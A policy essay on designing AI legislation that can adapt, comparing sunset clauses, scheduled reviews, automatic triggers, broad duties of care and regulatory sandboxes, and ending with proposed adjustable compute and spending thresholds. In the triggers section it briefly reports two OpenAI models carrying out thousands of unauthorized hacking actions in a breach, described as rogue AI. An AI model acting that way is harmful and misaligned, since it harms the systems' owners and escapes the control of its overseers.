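Even a well-chosen threshold will need changing. Legislators can provide for changes in advance in several ways, which differ most in what happens when officials or members of Congress do nothing.

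| Device | Who must act to change the rule | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Congress and the President, to keep it | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | The agency, or the legislature if the reviewer can only advise | The old rule stays |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody, once officials accept that the event has occurred | The new duty starts when the event occurs |
| Broad duty of care | Standards bodies, regulators and judges, who give it detail | The duty stays, but companies mostly decide what it means |
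| Regulatory sandbox | A company that applies for a waiver, and officials who grant it | The ordinary rule applies |

### Sunset clauses

Broadband Breakfast reported that the June 2026 House draft would have ended both its transparency and audit duties and its freeze on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them. Tying the two together gave companies that wanted the freeze a reason to help renew the duties. But three years is a short time to build a new profession of auditors, and few people would train for work that might end when the duties expired.

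A sunset clause, which ends a program on a set date unless Congress renews it, can shut down a program that still has broad support. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security regulate security at high-risk chemical plants for three years, and then extended the program repeatedly. It came to cover more than 3,000 sites with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Senate needed unanimous consent to pass it in time, but Republican Senator Rand Paul objected, and the program lapsed on July 28. Officials could no longer inspect the plants or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. Congress does not appear to have restored the program since.

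The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, even though business groups and many members of both parties wanted to keep it. Congress revived it in November, extending it to January 30, 2026, and then extended it again to September 30, 2026. The main reason to give a law an expiry date is to have it revised, but extensions of a few months leave no time for that.

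No majority in Congress had decided in either case that the law no longer worked. The obstacles to passing a bill normally protect existing laws, but when a law has a sunset, they hinder its renewal, so one senator can help end a program that almost everyone supports.

Sunset clauses have a better record when the regulated companies want renewal. Congress has renewed the drug industry's fees for FDA reviews six times since 1992, and has used the renewals to change what the agency must do in return. Drug companies want the fees renewed because reviews would slow if they lapsed. Most frontier developers, however, would benefit if the example rule expired, unless something they valued expired with it.

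### Scheduled review

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. If the agency misses the deadline, the existing standards stay in force, and anyone may sue to force the review.

The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, although scientists had learned in the meantime that much smaller amounts harm children. An environmental group in Missouri had to sue before the agency completed the review, which made the limit ten times stricter. Without a legal deadline, the group would have had a much weaker case. A review can also leave limits unchanged, as in 2020, when the EPA kept its limits for fine particles, though a new administration later tightened one.

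In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation for what they called planned adaptation. A program qualified if officials committed in advance to revising a rule and also worked to produce the knowledge they would need. Of 32 programs with some arrangement for revisiting their rules, only five qualified. The survey was a first attempt and did not measure whether those five made people safer, but it suggests that Congress often orders a review without arranging for anyone to gather new evidence first.

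California has tried to do both. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the disclosures and incident reports required by SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure.

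But the department can only recommend changes, and the old threshold stays in force until legislators pass a new one. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. That would have been faster, but it would also have let one elected official decide which companies the law covered.

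### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger lets legislators decide in advance what will happen if a particular event occurs. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a region that fails to reduce its smog by a deadline moves into a category with stricter requirements.

A law can also make a missed deadline trigger a new restriction. In 1984 Congress doubted that the EPA would ever finish its standards for treating hazardous waste, so it passed a law that would ban companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed its deadline. This gave industry a reason to want the standards, and the EPA issued the last major set in May 1990, just as the deadline arrived.

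A legal trigger causes problems when officials can disagree about whether it has been met. A 2007 law was to ban inefficient light bulbs starting in 2020 if the Energy Department failed to complete certain steps by 2017. The Trump administration decided in 2019 that the ban had not been triggered, and the Biden administration decided in 2022 that it had.

An AI law could use test results and incidents in the same way. If a model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, its developer would have to strengthen its security and tell the government without waiting for an order. But legislators have to guess which events will matter. In July 2026, two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days during the Hugging Face breach, according to another California Assembly analysis. The state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first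 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

A better trigger for the example rule would be any unauthorized access to an outside computer, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but officials could ignore the trivial ones and would learn about incidents that might otherwise go unreported.

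In November, advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also proposed an emergency power to stop models. Each time the state used it, the emergency services office would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. This is a useful idea because events, rather than fixed dates, would trigger revisions. The legislature would have to pass the proposal first.

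### Broad duties filled in by standards

Congress can keep technical details out of a law by imposing a general duty and leaving others to work out what it requires. The workplace safety law of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. In 2010 a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. OSHA had no standard on working with killer whales, but it used the general duty to make SeaWorld keep trainers at a distance during shows. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014.

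The case shows how widely a broad duty can apply, but it also shows a weakness. SeaWorld's own safety precautions and earlier incidents helped prove that the hazard was "recognized", and an AI agency would have much more trouble proving that about something no model had ever done. If officials never enforced the duty, it would have an effect only where companies were cautious on their own.

Technical standards can supply the missing detail, but they go out of date. When a federal regulation adopts a private standard, it adopts a specific edition, and an agency has to act again to adopt the next. In its first years, OSHA adopted exposure limits for several hundred chemicals, many from a list that industrial hygienists had published in 1968. In 1989 it tried to set or update limits for more than 400 substances in a single rule. A court threw the rule out in 1992 because the agency had not justified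 each limit separately, and most of the original limits still apply.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies fill in as they establish best practices. No official has to adopt a new edition of a standard, so good methods can spread quickly. But a company that openly follows a poor practice also satisfies much of the law.

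### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials waive or relax a rule for a limited trial and observe the results. Utah has run a small sandbox for AI since 2024, in which companies can negotiate lower penalties or extra time to fix violations. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House science office to waive a regulation for two years and could renew the waiver four times. If the agency responsible for the regulation did not answer in time, the office could treat that as consent. This reverses the usual default, in which a rule stays in force unless the agency acts, so an understaffed agency could have its rule waived because it failed to respond.

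Sandboxes work for problems that show up quickly, such as a medical chatbot giving bad advice. They can't test whether it is safe to waive a precaution against a rare disaster, because a two-year trial would almost certainly end without a disaster even if the precaution was needed.

A sandbox could help with test methods, though. A developer with a better way to detect dangerous biological knowledge could run it alongside the required test on several models. If the new method found everything the old one did and more, the agency could adopt it. The developer would still have to meet every requirement during the trial, so the public would bear little extra risk.

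### Flexible, but decided by Congress

The more freely an agency can revise a rule, the more easily a developer can argue in court that Congress never made the important decision. For example, if officials can set a threshold wherever they like, they decide which companies the law restricts. Congress can avoid this objection by writing precise numbers into the law, but those numbers become outdated as the technology changes.

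Congress has dealt with this before by setting a range. A 1922 law let the President raise or lower a tariff by up to half to equalize the costs of production at home and abroad. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1928, in the decision that first required an "intelligible principle". Congress had chosen the purpose, method and limits, and left the President to find the facts.

Adjustable thresholds also worry people who distrust the officials who will adjust them. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, one early critic of the FRONTIER Act objects that the regulator could threaten open-weight models by changing the thresholds. The July bill's computing-power threshold has the opposite problem, because officials could not lower it to cover the efficient models that Kaplan describes.

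The following terms would give the example rule room to change within limits that Congress had set:

1. The rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI, counting its affiliates and donated computing, and any other developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations.
2. A covered developer gives each new model a short screening test for every named capability. The model needs the full tests only if the results suggest that it could substantially help someone cause the harm.
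3. The agency may move the spending line between $500 million and $2 billion, and the computing line between 10^24 and 10^26. It must publish evidence that the change would cover dangerous models or release harmless ones.
4. By June 30 each year, the agency publishes a review of both lines and of the tests. The review lists every model it knows of that fell below the lines but had a named capability.
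5. If the review is more than 60 days late, the computing line falls to a third of its current level, but never below 10^24.
6. The rule has no expiry date. After five years, each chamber must vote on whether to end the power to stop releases. If it doesn't vote, the power continues.

Anthropic's spending would keep it covered however efficient its training became, and the same would be true of a start-up with rich investors and no revenue. The fifth term gives developers a reason to want the review on time, as the 1984 waste law did. If the agency missed two reviews in a row, the threshold would end up at about 1.1 × 10^24. Some small developers would then have to run the screening test, so the test should be cheap.

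The numbers are judgment calls, and a developer could still challenge the screening standard as too vague. But Congress would have chosen the dangers, the range and the default, so the agency would have much less discretion than under a general power to decide which models are risky. Members who worry about the power to stop releases would get a vote on it. Ending that power would still require the President's signature or a veto override, though, and either chamber could later change its rules to avoid the vote.

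A small team could still build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^24 operations, and only Congress could extend the rule to it. An agency could also publish a superficial review every June and change nothing. The list of models in the fourth term makes that harder, because outside researchers who had tested an open-weight model could point out that it was missing from the list, though they couldn't do this for a model that a company kept to itself.
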